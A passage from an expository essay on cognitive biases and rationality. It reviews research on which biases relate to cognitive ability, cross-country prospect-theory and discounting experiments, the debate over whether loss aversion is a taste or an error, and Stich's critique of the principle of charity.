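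Critics of bias research had used the same kind of argument. One of their targets was the four-card selection task, in which participants see cards marked A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on its other side. The right choices are A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone. In 1971 the psychologist N. E. Wetherick wrote that the task would be worth investigating if people who chose the 7 were more intelligent, but that he had seen no evidence of this.

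Stanovich and West later supplied some data. In a version of the selection task with everyday content, the 17 students who chose correctly averaged 1,270 on the SAT, while the 197 who did not averaged 1,187. Seventeen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large (*d* of about 0.8). When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 21, two thirds of students chose correctly and the gap shrank to a *d* of about 0.35. Stanovich and West suggest that ability matters most when intuition and careful reasoning give different answers, whereas with the drinking rule both lead to the same cards.

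Researchers can also test the principle by improving people's understanding. In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (1999), Stanovich and West did this and also compared people who already differed in ability and reflectiveness. When they explained the standard answers to the AIDS and cab problems, students showed no strong tendency to adopt those answers.

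Slovic and Tversky had earlier tested the effect of explanation on a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If we remove an 89% chance of $1 million from each option, she chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and she may now prefer the $5 million gamble. This switch violates standard decision theory, because we removed the same thing from both options. After reading arguments on both sides, Slovic and Tversky's participants found the case against the theory at least as convincing as the case for it.

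Stanovich and West reply that the theory allows the switch if regret counts as part of an outcome. Ending up with nothing may be much worse for someone who turned down a certain million. So the dispute is about what the woman is choosing between, and an analyst inferring her preferences has to decide whether her regret is something she cares about or a mistake to correct.

The method has a basic limit when it is used to compare cultures. Stanovich and West did all of this research in Western countries, and they accept that ability tests built for one culture are not suitable measures in another. If American and Korean students interpreted a sorting task differently, a correlation between one interpretation and high SAT scores would not show that it was the better one, because the SAT measures the skills that American universities look for. Stanovich and West found that training in mathematics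 and statistics had almost no correlation with performance on the bias tasks, so specialised teaching probably doesn't explain their results. But this finding doesn't rule out the broader influence of a school system that rewards abstract reasoning.

### Which biases abler people avoid

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) report seven studies in which many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, they found four tendencies that people with higher cognitive ability avoided more often.

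| Bias | Example | Related to ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on red two thirds of the time because it comes up two thirds of the time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd | Yes |
| Matching bias | Choosing the cards named in the rule in the four-card task | Yes |
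| Anchoring | Giving a higher estimate after seeing an arbitrary high number | No |
| Framing | Changing a choice when only its description changes | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Omission bias | Judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting | No |
| Myside bias | Judging evidence more kindly when it supports one's own view | No |

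Probability matching, or betting on each outcome as often as it occurs, wins fewer bets than always betting on the most likely outcome. If red comes up at random two thirds of the time, always betting on red wins 67% of bets, while matching wins (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%.

The 2008 results also include the conjunction effect among the biases unrelated to ability, although abler students had earlier done much better on the Linda problem. They had also done better on a framing problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One version describes the first program as saving 200 people for certain, and the other describes the same program as leading to 400 certain deaths. Among students who read both versions, those who chose the same program each time had higher ability than those who switched.

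The difference comes mainly from the study design. A student who sees both versions of a problem has a hint that the answers should match, and more able students use the hint better. In a between-subjects design, each student sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with. In such designs, framing, anchoring, outcome bias and conjunction effects are all largely independent of intelligence, according to Stanovich and West's 2014 article. People usually see only one version of a real choice, so these results may be the better guide to everyday behaviour.

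Instructions can provide the same kind of hint. In tests of belief bias, such as the argument about cigarettes, the experimenter tells students to ignore what they know, and more able students are better at this. Tests of myside bias usually don't include this instruction. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above and below the median for intelligence were equally biased.

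A test like this can easily miss a modest link. It compares the gap between the two versions among more able students with the gap among less able students. With equal groups, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall gap. The German car result is more convincing because it fits a wider pattern. In related research on 15 biased beliefs, such as smokers' doubts about the harm of secondhand smoke, the bias was never smaller among more able students. However, some of these beliefs may not result from bias, since people who doubt that smoke is harmful may be more willing to smoke.

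All these samples consisted of university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which weakens correlations with ability. If students' ability scores are spread only two thirds as widely, a correlation of .20 among students corresponds to about .29 in the population, assuming the relationship is linear. A correlation of exactly zero would stay zero.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

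Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005) uses short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

The arithmetic is easy, so the usual interpretation is that people who answer 10 cents could have solved the problem but didn't check their first thought. Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard made the mistake. Stanovich and West call the underlying reluctance to put effort into thinking "miserly processing".

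Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that the test helped predict performance on bias tasks even after they accounted for intelligence and other individual differences. They argue that this is because intelligence tests don't measure whether people bother to think. The Cognitive Reflection Test also has the advantage that it measures behaviour, whereas questionnaires about thinking style depend on people's descriptions of themselves.

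Still, scores don't measure reflection alone. Frederick found a correlation of .44 between the test and the SAT, and Toplak and colleagues accept that the test probably measures both ability and disposition. Someone may also think of the correct answer, 5 cents, immediately. Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be right with their first, intuitive answers to reasoning problems. A correct answer could therefore come from long practice with such problems rather than from resisting a tempting wrong one. The test may also predict performance on bias tasks partly because many of those tasks are similar short word problems with a tempting wrong answer.

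### Whether there is one trait of rationality

If rationality were a single trait, people who resist one bias would tend to resist the others. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of underlying abilities that could account for the correlations among many tests. A test's loading is its correlation with such an ability.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave four bias tasks and ten tests of cognitive ability to 331 people aged 18 to 35. About half had never attended college, so the sample was more varied than most. Participants solved seven conjunction problems like Linda's and ten four-card problems. They also answered questions that set a stereotype against a base rate, such as one about someone who fit a male stereotype but was drawn at random from 996 women and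 4 men. The fourth task required calculations like those in the medical problem.

On the fourth task, more able people gave answers further from the correct one. People who did well on the other three bias tasks also did worse on this one, so the researchers left it out of their rationality factor. The scoring may have caused these results. In one item, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5% of cases but also gives a positive result for 0.5% of healthy people. The right answer is 67%. A person who uses the test's accuracy but forgets the base rate answers 99.5%, which is off by about 33 points. An uninformed guess of 50% is off by only 17 points, so it scores better than this partly correct reasoning.

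The three remaining tasks formed a factor with loadings of .86 for the conjunction problems, .57 for the stereotypes and .33 for the cards. But a one-factor model of three tests has three loadings to explain only three correlations. These were .49 (conjunction and stereotypes), .29 (conjunction and cards) and .19 (stereotypes and cards). The squared loading of the conjunction problems is therefore .49 × .29/.19, or about .75, which gives a loading of about .86. Most sets of three positive correlations would produce a factor this way, so finding one is weak evidence that the tasks measure the same thing.

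The correlations suggest something narrower than general rationality. Correcting for random error in the scores, using the published reliabilities, raises the correlation between the conjunction and stereotype tasks from .49 to about .87. Their correlations with the card task are only about .43 and .34. The first two tasks have nearly the same structure, in which a vivid description of a person suggests one answer but probability requires another. The card task has no such description. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that their factor mostly reflects reasoning about probability and that the tasks' similar format may have strengthened it.

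Participants also found the card task extremely hard, solving an average of 0.74 problems out of ten. They had to choose two of the four cards, which gives six possible pairs, so random guessing would have solved about 1.7 problems if both cards had to be right. Most people were therefore following the same misleading cue, which leaves few differences between individuals to measure.

The rationality factor correlated .54 with general intelligence. After accounting for intelligence, the bias tasks still shared some variance, with remaining loadings of .73, .48 and .27. Most of this shared variance again reflected the link between the conjunction and stereotype tasks, so it is weak evidence for a separate trait of rationality.

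Burgoyne and colleagues also propose that controlling one's attention helps people block the first answer that comes to mind. In their data, attention control fully accounted for the link between rationality and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. But attention control initially correlated so highly (.93) with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, that the two were almost indistinguishable. The researchers could separate them only after removing one of the four attention tasks, so their conclusion about attention depends partly on that choice.

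Broader batteries also give little evidence of a single trait. Burgoyne and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Predrag Teovanović and colleagues (2015), in which one factor was not enough to describe performance on bias tasks. Stanovich and West similarly think that rationality has many components, including habits of thought and knowledge of statistics, and that no single kind of problem can measure it. On this view, a "rationality quotient" would be more like an overall school grade than a measure of one ability.

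Scores that combine many components do correlate with cognitive ability and life outcomes. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007) used the Decision-Making Competence inventory. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, its scores correlated .61 with a standard test of fluid intelligence. People with low scores also reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers accounted for fluid intelligence. Total scores on a 20-part battery built by Stanovich's group correlated .695 with a short test of cognitive ability.

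These correlations complicate Stanovich and West's claim that intelligence tests miss much of good thinking. They cite correlations of .20 to .35 between ability and single tasks on probability and scientific reasoning. But single tasks are noisy and narrow, and adding up their scores brings out what the tasks share. The total score on the 20-part battery shares nearly half its variance with ability. The claim is more convincing for biases like anchoring and myside bias, which show little or no relationship with ability.

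### How well a score describes one person

A bias can be easy to demonstrate in a group and still be hard to measure in individuals. Suppose an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates by 20 points on average, people's true susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of only 3 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 people, the average shift has a standard error of about 1 point, so the effect is clear. Yet true differences make up only 3²/(3² + 10²), or 8%, of the variance in people's scores, so ranking people by score would mostly reflect random error.

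Now suppose another bias shifts answers by only 5 points on average, but people's true susceptibility has a standard deviation of 10. With the same measurement error, half of the variance in scores reflects true differences, so this weaker effect is a much better measure of individuals. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox, because experimenters prefer effects that nearly everyone shows, and those effects are poor measures of how people differ.

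Averaging ten measurements of the first bias would raise its reliability from .08 to .47. In one of Burgoyne and colleagues' attention tests, participants identified the colour of words that sometimes spelled a different colour, and with 486 trials the reliability was .74. A bias task can't easily use hundreds of trials, because people who have seen several versions of the Linda problem may work out what it is testing. The four bias tasks had reliabilities between .44 and .69, while the ability tests had reliabilities between .72 and .91.

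Many bias scores are also unreliable because they are differences between two answers. To measure framing in one person, for example, a researcher subtracts the response to one version of a question from the response to the other. If each response has a reliability of .8 and the two correlate at .7, the difference has a reliability of (.8 − .7)/(1 − .7), or only .33. The subtraction removes most of what is stable about the person and keeps the noise from both answers. If each person sees only one version, as in the experiment with the German car, researchers can't calculate an individual score.

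A test's reliability matters to anyone who wants to correct a person's choices for that person's own biases. In Burgoyne and colleagues' stereotype task, people gave the normative answer 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points and a reliability of .46. If someone scores 83%, the best estimate of their true score under the usual assumptions is 37 + .46 × (83 − 37), or about 58%. An analyst who took the 83% at face value would treat this person as far less biased than the evidence supports.

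## Choice experiments run in many countries

A bias test measures how far a person's answers depart from a norm. Economists more often fit a formula to people's choices and describe each person by the formula's parameters, such as how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. Researchers have estimated such parameters in dozens of countries. People everywhere might depart from standard theory in the same direction but by different amounts.

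### Prospect theory

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of risky choice, people weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe choices that break this rule. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation, and give some probabilities too much weight and others too little.

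L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, use a simple version of the theory for small amounts of money. The value function is

*v*(*x*) = *x* for gains and *v*(*x*) = λ*x* for losses,

where λ measures loss aversion. If λ = 2, losing $100 hurts twice as much as winning $100 pleases. A second function turns each probability *p* into a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = exp(−*b*(−ln *p*)ᵃ).

The parameter *a* measures sensitivity to changes in probability. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the weight equals the probability. When *a* is smaller, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. For gains, *b* measures pessimism, because a higher *b* lowers the weight on winning. Losses have their own *a* and *b*.

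Across all the countries they studied, l'Haridon and Vieider estimated *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.91 for gains, and λ = 1.94. With these values, a 10% chance of winning has a weight of 0.22, and a 90% chance has a weight of 0.79. A typical participant would therefore value a 10% chance of €20 at about €4.50, above its average payoff of €2, and a 90% chance at about €15.80, below its average payoff of €18.

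The same numbers reproduce one of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known results. Most of their participants preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. In prospect theory, the 80% chance has a weight of 0.69, so the gamble is worth about 2,770, less than the certain 3,000. In the second choice, the 20% and 25% chances have weights of 0.30 and 0.33, so the 4,000 gamble is worth about 1,190 and the 3,000 gamble about 990.

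The man who refused a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 also fits the theory. With the worldwide estimates, a win of $110 adds 53 to the value of the toss and a loss of $100 subtracts 92. He would refuse until the prize reached about $190.

### The same questions in 19 countries

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated 17 of the original 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the sums of money to local incomes. The original participants had a clear preference on 16 of the questions. In the pooled data from all countries, the new participants had the same preference on 15 of these. They split almost evenly on the other, a choice between a 20% chance of a larger sum and a 25% chance of a smaller one.

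Prospect theory is mainly about how answers change between related questions, such as the two choices involving 3,000 and 4,000. Twelve of the 13 such comparisons replicated in the pooled data, and ten replicated in every country. All the failures concerned the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they stand to lose.

The effect sizes matched the 1979 results less well. About 77% of the effects on single questions were smaller than in 1979, and answers to every question varied between countries by more than chance would explain. But four of the 13 comparisons between questions showed no clear variation between countries, including two of the three that tested people's preference for outcomes that are certain. How people's answers change from one question to another may therefore be more consistent across countries than the answers are.

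Individuals followed the theory less closely than the averages suggest. Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the answers to pairs of related questions, but people answering at random would score about 75%, because only one of the four possible combinations of answers to each pair conflicts with the theory. It is more informative to compare the 47% of answer pairs that fit only prospect theory with the 9% that showed the opposite pattern. Even so, the most common result for an individual was to break expected utility theory in the predicted direction on five of the 13 comparisons.

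Fourteen of the 19 countries were in Europe, none was in Africa or South Asia, and two thirds of the participants had been to university. The study is strong evidence that the original results were not a fluke, but it covers only a small part of the world's cultural variety.

### Parameter values in 30 countries

L'Haridon and Vieider covered a wider range of countries and measured each person in more detail. They tested 2,939 students in 30 countries on every inhabited continent. In each of 28 tasks, students compared a gamble with a list of alternatives, usually sure amounts of money. The point in the list where they switched between the gamble and the alternative showed what the gamble was worth to them. One choice counted for real money, in amounts adjusted for local prices.

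For gains, students' sensitivity to probability was below 0.9 in all 30 countries, so they reacted too little to changes in the middle of the probability scale. Loss aversion also appeared in every country. Decisions about losses were less regular, and in Guatemala the weights for losses were almost equal to the probabilities.

The parameter values differed considerably between countries. Students in poorer countries were less pessimistic about gains and generally took more risks. American students overweighted only probabilities below about 30%, a figure researchers had often treated as typical of people in general, whereas students in countries such as Ethiopia and Nicaragua overweighted probabilities up to well above 50%.

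L'Haridon and Vieider also used the model to estimate the share of variation in each parameter that lies between countries. The last column of this table converts those shares into the typical gap between two randomly chosen countries, measured in standard deviations within a country.

| Parameter | Share of variance between countries | Typical gap between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism about gains | 13% | 0.55 |
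| Optimism about losses | 6% | 0.4 |
| Sensitivity to probability | over 30% | 0.9 or more |
| Loss aversion | about 30% | about 0.9 |
| Noise in answers | about 30% | about 0.9 |

Most of the variation is still within countries, but some of the between-country shares are large compared with those in the laboratory studies. This is partly because the model estimates noise separately, while most comparisons of groups count it as variation between individuals. Students in one country are also probably more alike than its whole population, which would make countries look more different. The result for noise matters for preference inference because a model with one consistency parameter for everyone assumes that people are equally consistent in every country.

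People in two countries can differ on one parameter and still behave similarly. In their *Supplement to "All over the map"*, l'Haridon and Vieider estimate that the loss-aversion parameter λ is about 0.9 higher in Cambodia than in the United States (roughly 2.5 compared with 1.6). Taken alone, these values suggest a Cambodian student would need a prize of about $250 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss, while an American student would need about $160. But the Cambodian students also gave much less weight to a 50% chance of losing (0.38, compared with 0.51). When we use all the parameters, the required prizes are about $190 and $180. Most of the apparent difference in loss aversion cancels out, so it would be a mistake to combine one country's λ with another country's probability weights.

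National averages can also mislead about individuals. Students in poorer countries were more tolerant of risk, but other research finds that richer people within a country usually take more risks. Using the pattern between countries to predict how a rich and a poor Ethiopian differ would probably get the direction wrong. The national pattern doesn't seem to be explained by students in poor countries being unusually wealthy, since a representative sample of rural Ethiopians had similar risk attitudes to the Ethiopian students.

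### Culture, income and the way of asking

Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Thorsten Hens (2015) surveyed economics students in 53 countries about hypothetical lotteries. On average, students in every country avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, but the strength of these tendencies varied. Rieger and colleagues linked the variation partly to culture, especially to a national score for how uncomfortable people are with uncertainty. In L'Haridon and Vieider's data, such cultural scores explained almost nothing. National income and a few other economic facts explained about 40% to 70% of the differences between countries, depending on the parameter.

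The survey method may explain some of the disagreement. According to l'Haridon and Vieider, Rieger and colleagues asked students how much they would pay for a chance to win. Anyone who pays $20 for a ticket can lose $20, so answers meant to measure attitudes to gains also reflect loss aversion. L'Haridon and Vieider also say the survey used too few kinds of lottery to estimate separate probability weights for gains and losses. They are a rival team, but the problem with ticket prices is real.

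The Global Preference Survey has by far the best sample, with 80,000 people in 76 countries and a representative sample in each. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) used it to measure attitudes to risk and delay, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours or punish unfairness. These preferences differed substantially between countries, but even more between people within a country. They also varied with age, gender and cognitive ability, partly in different ways in different countries, so a correction for age estimated in one country may not work in another.

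The survey measures how much risk people are willing to take, but its answers can't be used to estimate λ or probability weights, so it doesn't test whether prospect theory holds in 76 countries. Which factors predict the national averages also depends on the measure. In one analysis of the survey data, attitudes to risk were strongly related to a country's genetic diversity and only weakly to its income, while l'Haridon and Vieider found the reverse in their experiment. They suggest that a question about willingness to take risks measures more than attitudes to known probabilities.

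### Waiting for a reward

Most people would rather have money now than later. In the standard model, a reward *x* that arrives after *t* years is worth δᵗ*x* today, where δ is below 1. Someone who is indifferent between $500 today and $550 in a year has a δ of 500/550, or about 0.91. Because δ stays the same from year to year, the model implies that adding the same delay to both options never changes the choice.

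People with present bias break this rule because they give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately. A common model multiplies every delayed reward by a further factor *k*, also below 1, so that its value is *k*δᵗ*x*. Suppose a woman has *k* = 0.9 and δ = 0.95. For her, $550 in a year is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 550, or about $470, so she takes $500 today. If both payments are a year further away, the $500 is worth about $428 and the $550 about $447, so she plans to wait. When the year has passed, she changes her mind and takes the $500. An analyst inferring her preferences has to choose between her plan and her later decision.

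Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested choices like these with 13,629 people in 61 countries. They looked for five departures from the standard model, including present bias, and found them at consistent rates across the sample. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly. As with risk, the pattern was widespread but varied in strength. Inequality, high inflation and worse financial conditions were associated with more extreme or inconsistent long-term choices.

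Some of this variation reflects people's circumstances rather than their patience. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health illustrates the experiment with a choice between $500 today and $550 in 12 months. If prices rise by 20% a year, the later payment buys only what $458 buys now, so even a perfectly patient person should take the $500. Someone who can't pay this month's rent also has a good reason not to wait. A model that ignores these circumstances would estimate a low δ and wrongly predict that the person will keep choosing the earlier payment after prices stabilise or the rent is paid.

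### Scoring consistency

All these estimates assume a particular formula, but economists can also test whether a person's choices fit any stable preferences. In a typical experiment, participants divide a budget between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. The price of a dollar in each account changes from round to round.

Suppose a man has 100 tokens to spend in each of two rounds. In the first round, a dollar in the heads account costs 1 token and a dollar in the tails account costs 2. He buys $20 in heads and $40 in tails. In the second round the prices switch, and he buys $40 in heads and $20 in tails. Each purchase costs 100 tokens, but in each round he could have bought the other round's combination for 80. His choices imply that he prefers the first combination to the second and the second to the first, which is impossible if his preferences are stable and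 he likes having more money.

The usual score, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious such contradictions are. Researchers compare the combinations as if every budget had been smaller, and the score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradictions disappear. If we treat the man as having had only 80 tokens in each round, he could not have bought the other combination with tokens to spare, so his score is 0.8. A person with no contradictions scores 1. With more rounds, researchers also check for longer cycles, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

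In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave 25 such budgets to 1,182 adults from a large Dutch household panel. The average score was about 0.88. Men, younger people, and people with more education or higher incomes were more consistent. Among people with similar incomes, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. This link suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthy.

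Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023) compared university students in Tanzania and the United States in *The Development Gap in Economic Rationality of Future Elites*. Most students in both countries were close to consistent. The Americans scored substantially higher on consistency, but the gap was much smaller than on a standard test of cognitive ability. The Americans' higher consistency agrees with l'Haridon and Vieider's finding that answers were noisier in poorer countries. Familiarity with graphs and abstract tests could contribute to both results, so they don't show that Tanzanian students are less consistent in everyday decisions.

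Unwise choices can still get a high score. Someone who always puts every token in the tails account is perfectly consistent, even when a dollar in the heads account costs half as much and is just as likely to pay out. A person with a stable bias can also score 1. A low score may come from careless answers or from tastes that changed during the experiment. The score therefore measures how well some set of preferences could describe the choices, but not whether those preferences are what the person really wants.

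### Whether loss aversion is a taste or an error

If a woman refuses a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100, an assistant that copies her refusal gives up $25 on average each time. That is worth it if she really dislikes losing that much, but not if she misjudged the bet. λ summarises her choice in either case, and a later section gives a proof that choices alone can't distinguish a dislike of losing from a misjudgment.

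Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for evidence by comparing lotteries with versions that carried no risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as a set with $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other 10. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all the boxes, which is a certain $22.50 in this example. Risk preferences can't justify valuing this mirror at any other amount.

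Participants nevertheless undervalued mirrors like this one and overvalued those with money in only a few boxes, just as they did with lotteries, and they showed the opposite pattern for losses. In the main experiment, with 184 people, the whole pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. For example, a participant who weights losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse a mirror in which half the boxes contain $14 and half contain −$10, even though it pays a certain $2. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from average value with lotteries (*r* = .62). Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake people make because the boxes' value is hard to work out.

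Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused participants. In a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. He also reports that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

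Confusion can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers at random on a scale from €0 to €20 gives €10 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of €20 and too little for a 90% chance. Suppose 30% of people answer at random and everyone else gives each gamble's exact expected value. The mean valuations would be €4.40 and €15.60, almost the same as the worldwide estimates of €4.50 and €15.80, even though nobody weighted probabilities as the theory describes.

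This is a concern for l'Haridon and Vieider's study, which also used lists running from the lowest to the highest outcome. More random answers in poorer countries would look like lower sensitivity to probability there. But random answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A person answering at random would value the 10% chance above the 90% chance about half the time, so if 30% of people answered at random, about 15% would give incoherent answers, far more than the 3% in earlier experiments. This check would miss people who always marked the middle of the list, though. Random answers are less of a concern for the 19-country replication because participants chose between two options, so random answers would only have moved the results towards an even split. That may be one reason its effects were smaller than the original ones.

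Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the comprehension questions, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors with mirrors still correlated with departures from expected value on lotteries. Both sides can be right about these figures, because many careful participants valued mirrors exactly and the rest erred mostly in one direction. But random answers also produce errors in that direction, because a scale that ends at $25 has much more room above $2.50 than below it. The mean therefore can't distinguish a shared rule of thumb from careless answers. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that his paper doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of what people choose, so the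 dispute is about why they choose it.

Experiments with simple choices between two options have given conflicting results. Oprea cites work by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while Simonsohn describes an experiment by George Wu in which people treated the two very differently.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It studied the reluctance to take small risks and the switch between the choices involving 3,000 and 4,000. When the researchers made it obvious that a task involved no risk, or considered only tasks that participants had understood, both patterns remained strong in risky choices but became much weaker in riskless ones. This is the best evidence so far that Oprea's mirrors overstate the role of error in these patterns.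 It doesn't show that the risky choices express real tastes, because even people who understood the riskless tasks chose objectively worse options a substantial share of the time. They may make similar mistakes with risk, where there is no correct answer to check their choices against.

There are other signs that some loss aversion is error. L'Haridon and Vieider found slightly lower loss aversion among students with better grades, and they cite studies in which it was weaker among professional traders and among people who had to give reasons for their choices. But these findings could also mean that experience and reflection change what people want. An estimate of λ probably mixes a dislike of losing with mistakes, in proportions that nobody has measured and that may differ between countries.

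## Whether diverse reasoning counts against charitable interpretation

An analyst who treats loss aversion as a taste interprets people charitably, because on that reading they chose what they wanted. Treating it as a mistake is less charitable but might be right. Interpreters would have much less freedom to choose between these readings if people had to reason well to have beliefs at all. Stich has used the diversity of human reasoning to argue that people don't have to.

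### The argument from diversity

The argument, which draws on Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* and several of his papers, turns on three claims that can't all be true:

1. Anyone who has beliefs reasons largely as we think people should.
2. Some people reason very differently from that.
3. Those people have beliefs.

The first claim, the principle of charity in this demanding form, is false if some believers reason very differently from us. A defender of charity could reply that such people have something other than beliefs. But then "belief" would apply only to minds like ours, and lacking beliefs would not be a defect. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, leaves room for this possibility by writing about "cognitive states" instead of beliefs. His term covers whatever animals, young children and any adults with very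 different minds use to store information about the world.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett each defended a version of charity. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Davidson's claim that making sense of other people, however odd their behaviour, "requires us to find a great deal of reason and truth in them". Davidson argues this because we have to work out both what people mean and what they believe from the same remarks. If a woman calls a whale a fish, she may be wrong about whales, or her word "fish" may mean any animal that lives in the sea. We can only begin to decide by assuming she is right about most things. A Lander University summary divides Davidson's principle into two parts: interpreters should look for logical consistency in a speaker's thought, and assume that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as they would.

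In an example that Stich (2011) quotes in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Dennett says we can predict a chess computer's next move by working out what a good move would be, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett thinks we treat people the same way when we explain what they do by their beliefs and desires. On this view, as Stich (1985) describes it in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, we assume that people believe what they ought to believe, given what they have perceived, and act rationally on it. Dennett says that when someone contradicts himself, no coherent description of his beliefs is available.

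If Dennett is right that having beliefs requires rationality, no experiment could show that people infer irrationally. To infer is to form new beliefs from old ones, so a creature too irrational to have beliefs could not infer.

Stich replies with a version of the four-card task. A mask covers half of each card, and participants say which hidden halves they need to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. In one group of 128 university students, only five answered correctly. Some participants said they needed to uncover only the card with a circle showing on its left. The experimenters then had them uncover that card and another that showed no circle on its right. The second card turned out to have a circle on its left. Many agreed that it broke the rule but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first.

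It seems natural to describe these people as having inconsistent beliefs. A charitable interpreter could suggest that they misunderstood the word "need", but would have to explain why they still misunderstood it after seeing a card that broke the rule.

Stich suggests that when we describe people's beliefs, we assume they are similar to us rather than fully rational. We can easily describe errors that we can imagine making ourselves, such as choosing the wrong card. We have trouble only when we can't imagine making the error, for example if someone sincerely says that it is raining and not raining in the same place. This explains why a blatant contradiction makes us suspect that we have misunderstood the speaker. Dennett had taken that suspicion as evidence for charity.

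But if having beliefs depends on similarity to the interpreter, as Stich proposes, the same person might have beliefs according to one interpreter and none according to another, so "belief" would be parochial on this account too.

The stronger the version of charity the argument attacks, the less diversity it needs. A single reasoning error by anyone refutes the claim that believers are perfectly rational. Thagard and Nisbett, in *Rationality and Charity* (1983), distinguish five strengths of the principle and argue that the strong ones make behaviour harder to understand. They think we sometimes have good reasons to translate what people say as contradictory or absurd. Stich concedes that having beliefs requires some minimal rationality, though he denies that there is a fixed core of inferences every believer must make. The four-card task results don't threaten a requirement that weak, because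 the people who failed the task understood the instructions, remembered the rule and gave reasons for their answers.

Stich argues that evolution does not guarantee more than minimal rationality. The opposing argument is that animals with true beliefs should survive more often. Stich answers it with experiments in which John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode, the rats avoided that flavour. Suppose a wild rat falls ill ten times and only three of the illnesses come from food. If it avoids whatever it last ate each time, it will be wrong about seven foods, but it will never eat the same poison twice. Natural selection can favour such a rule because skipping a harmless food does little harm and a second dose of poison may kill. *The anastylosis of reason* (1992), a critical review that disagrees with the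 other five chapters of Stich's book, accepts the chapter on evolution.

### Cohen's defence of human competence

L. Jonathan Cohen published a different defence of human rationality in 1981. According to Stich, Cohen begins by asking how we know which inferences are good. He answers that we have to start from intuitions, our untutored inclinations to judge a particular inference right or wrong, and then look for the simplest principles that fit most of them.

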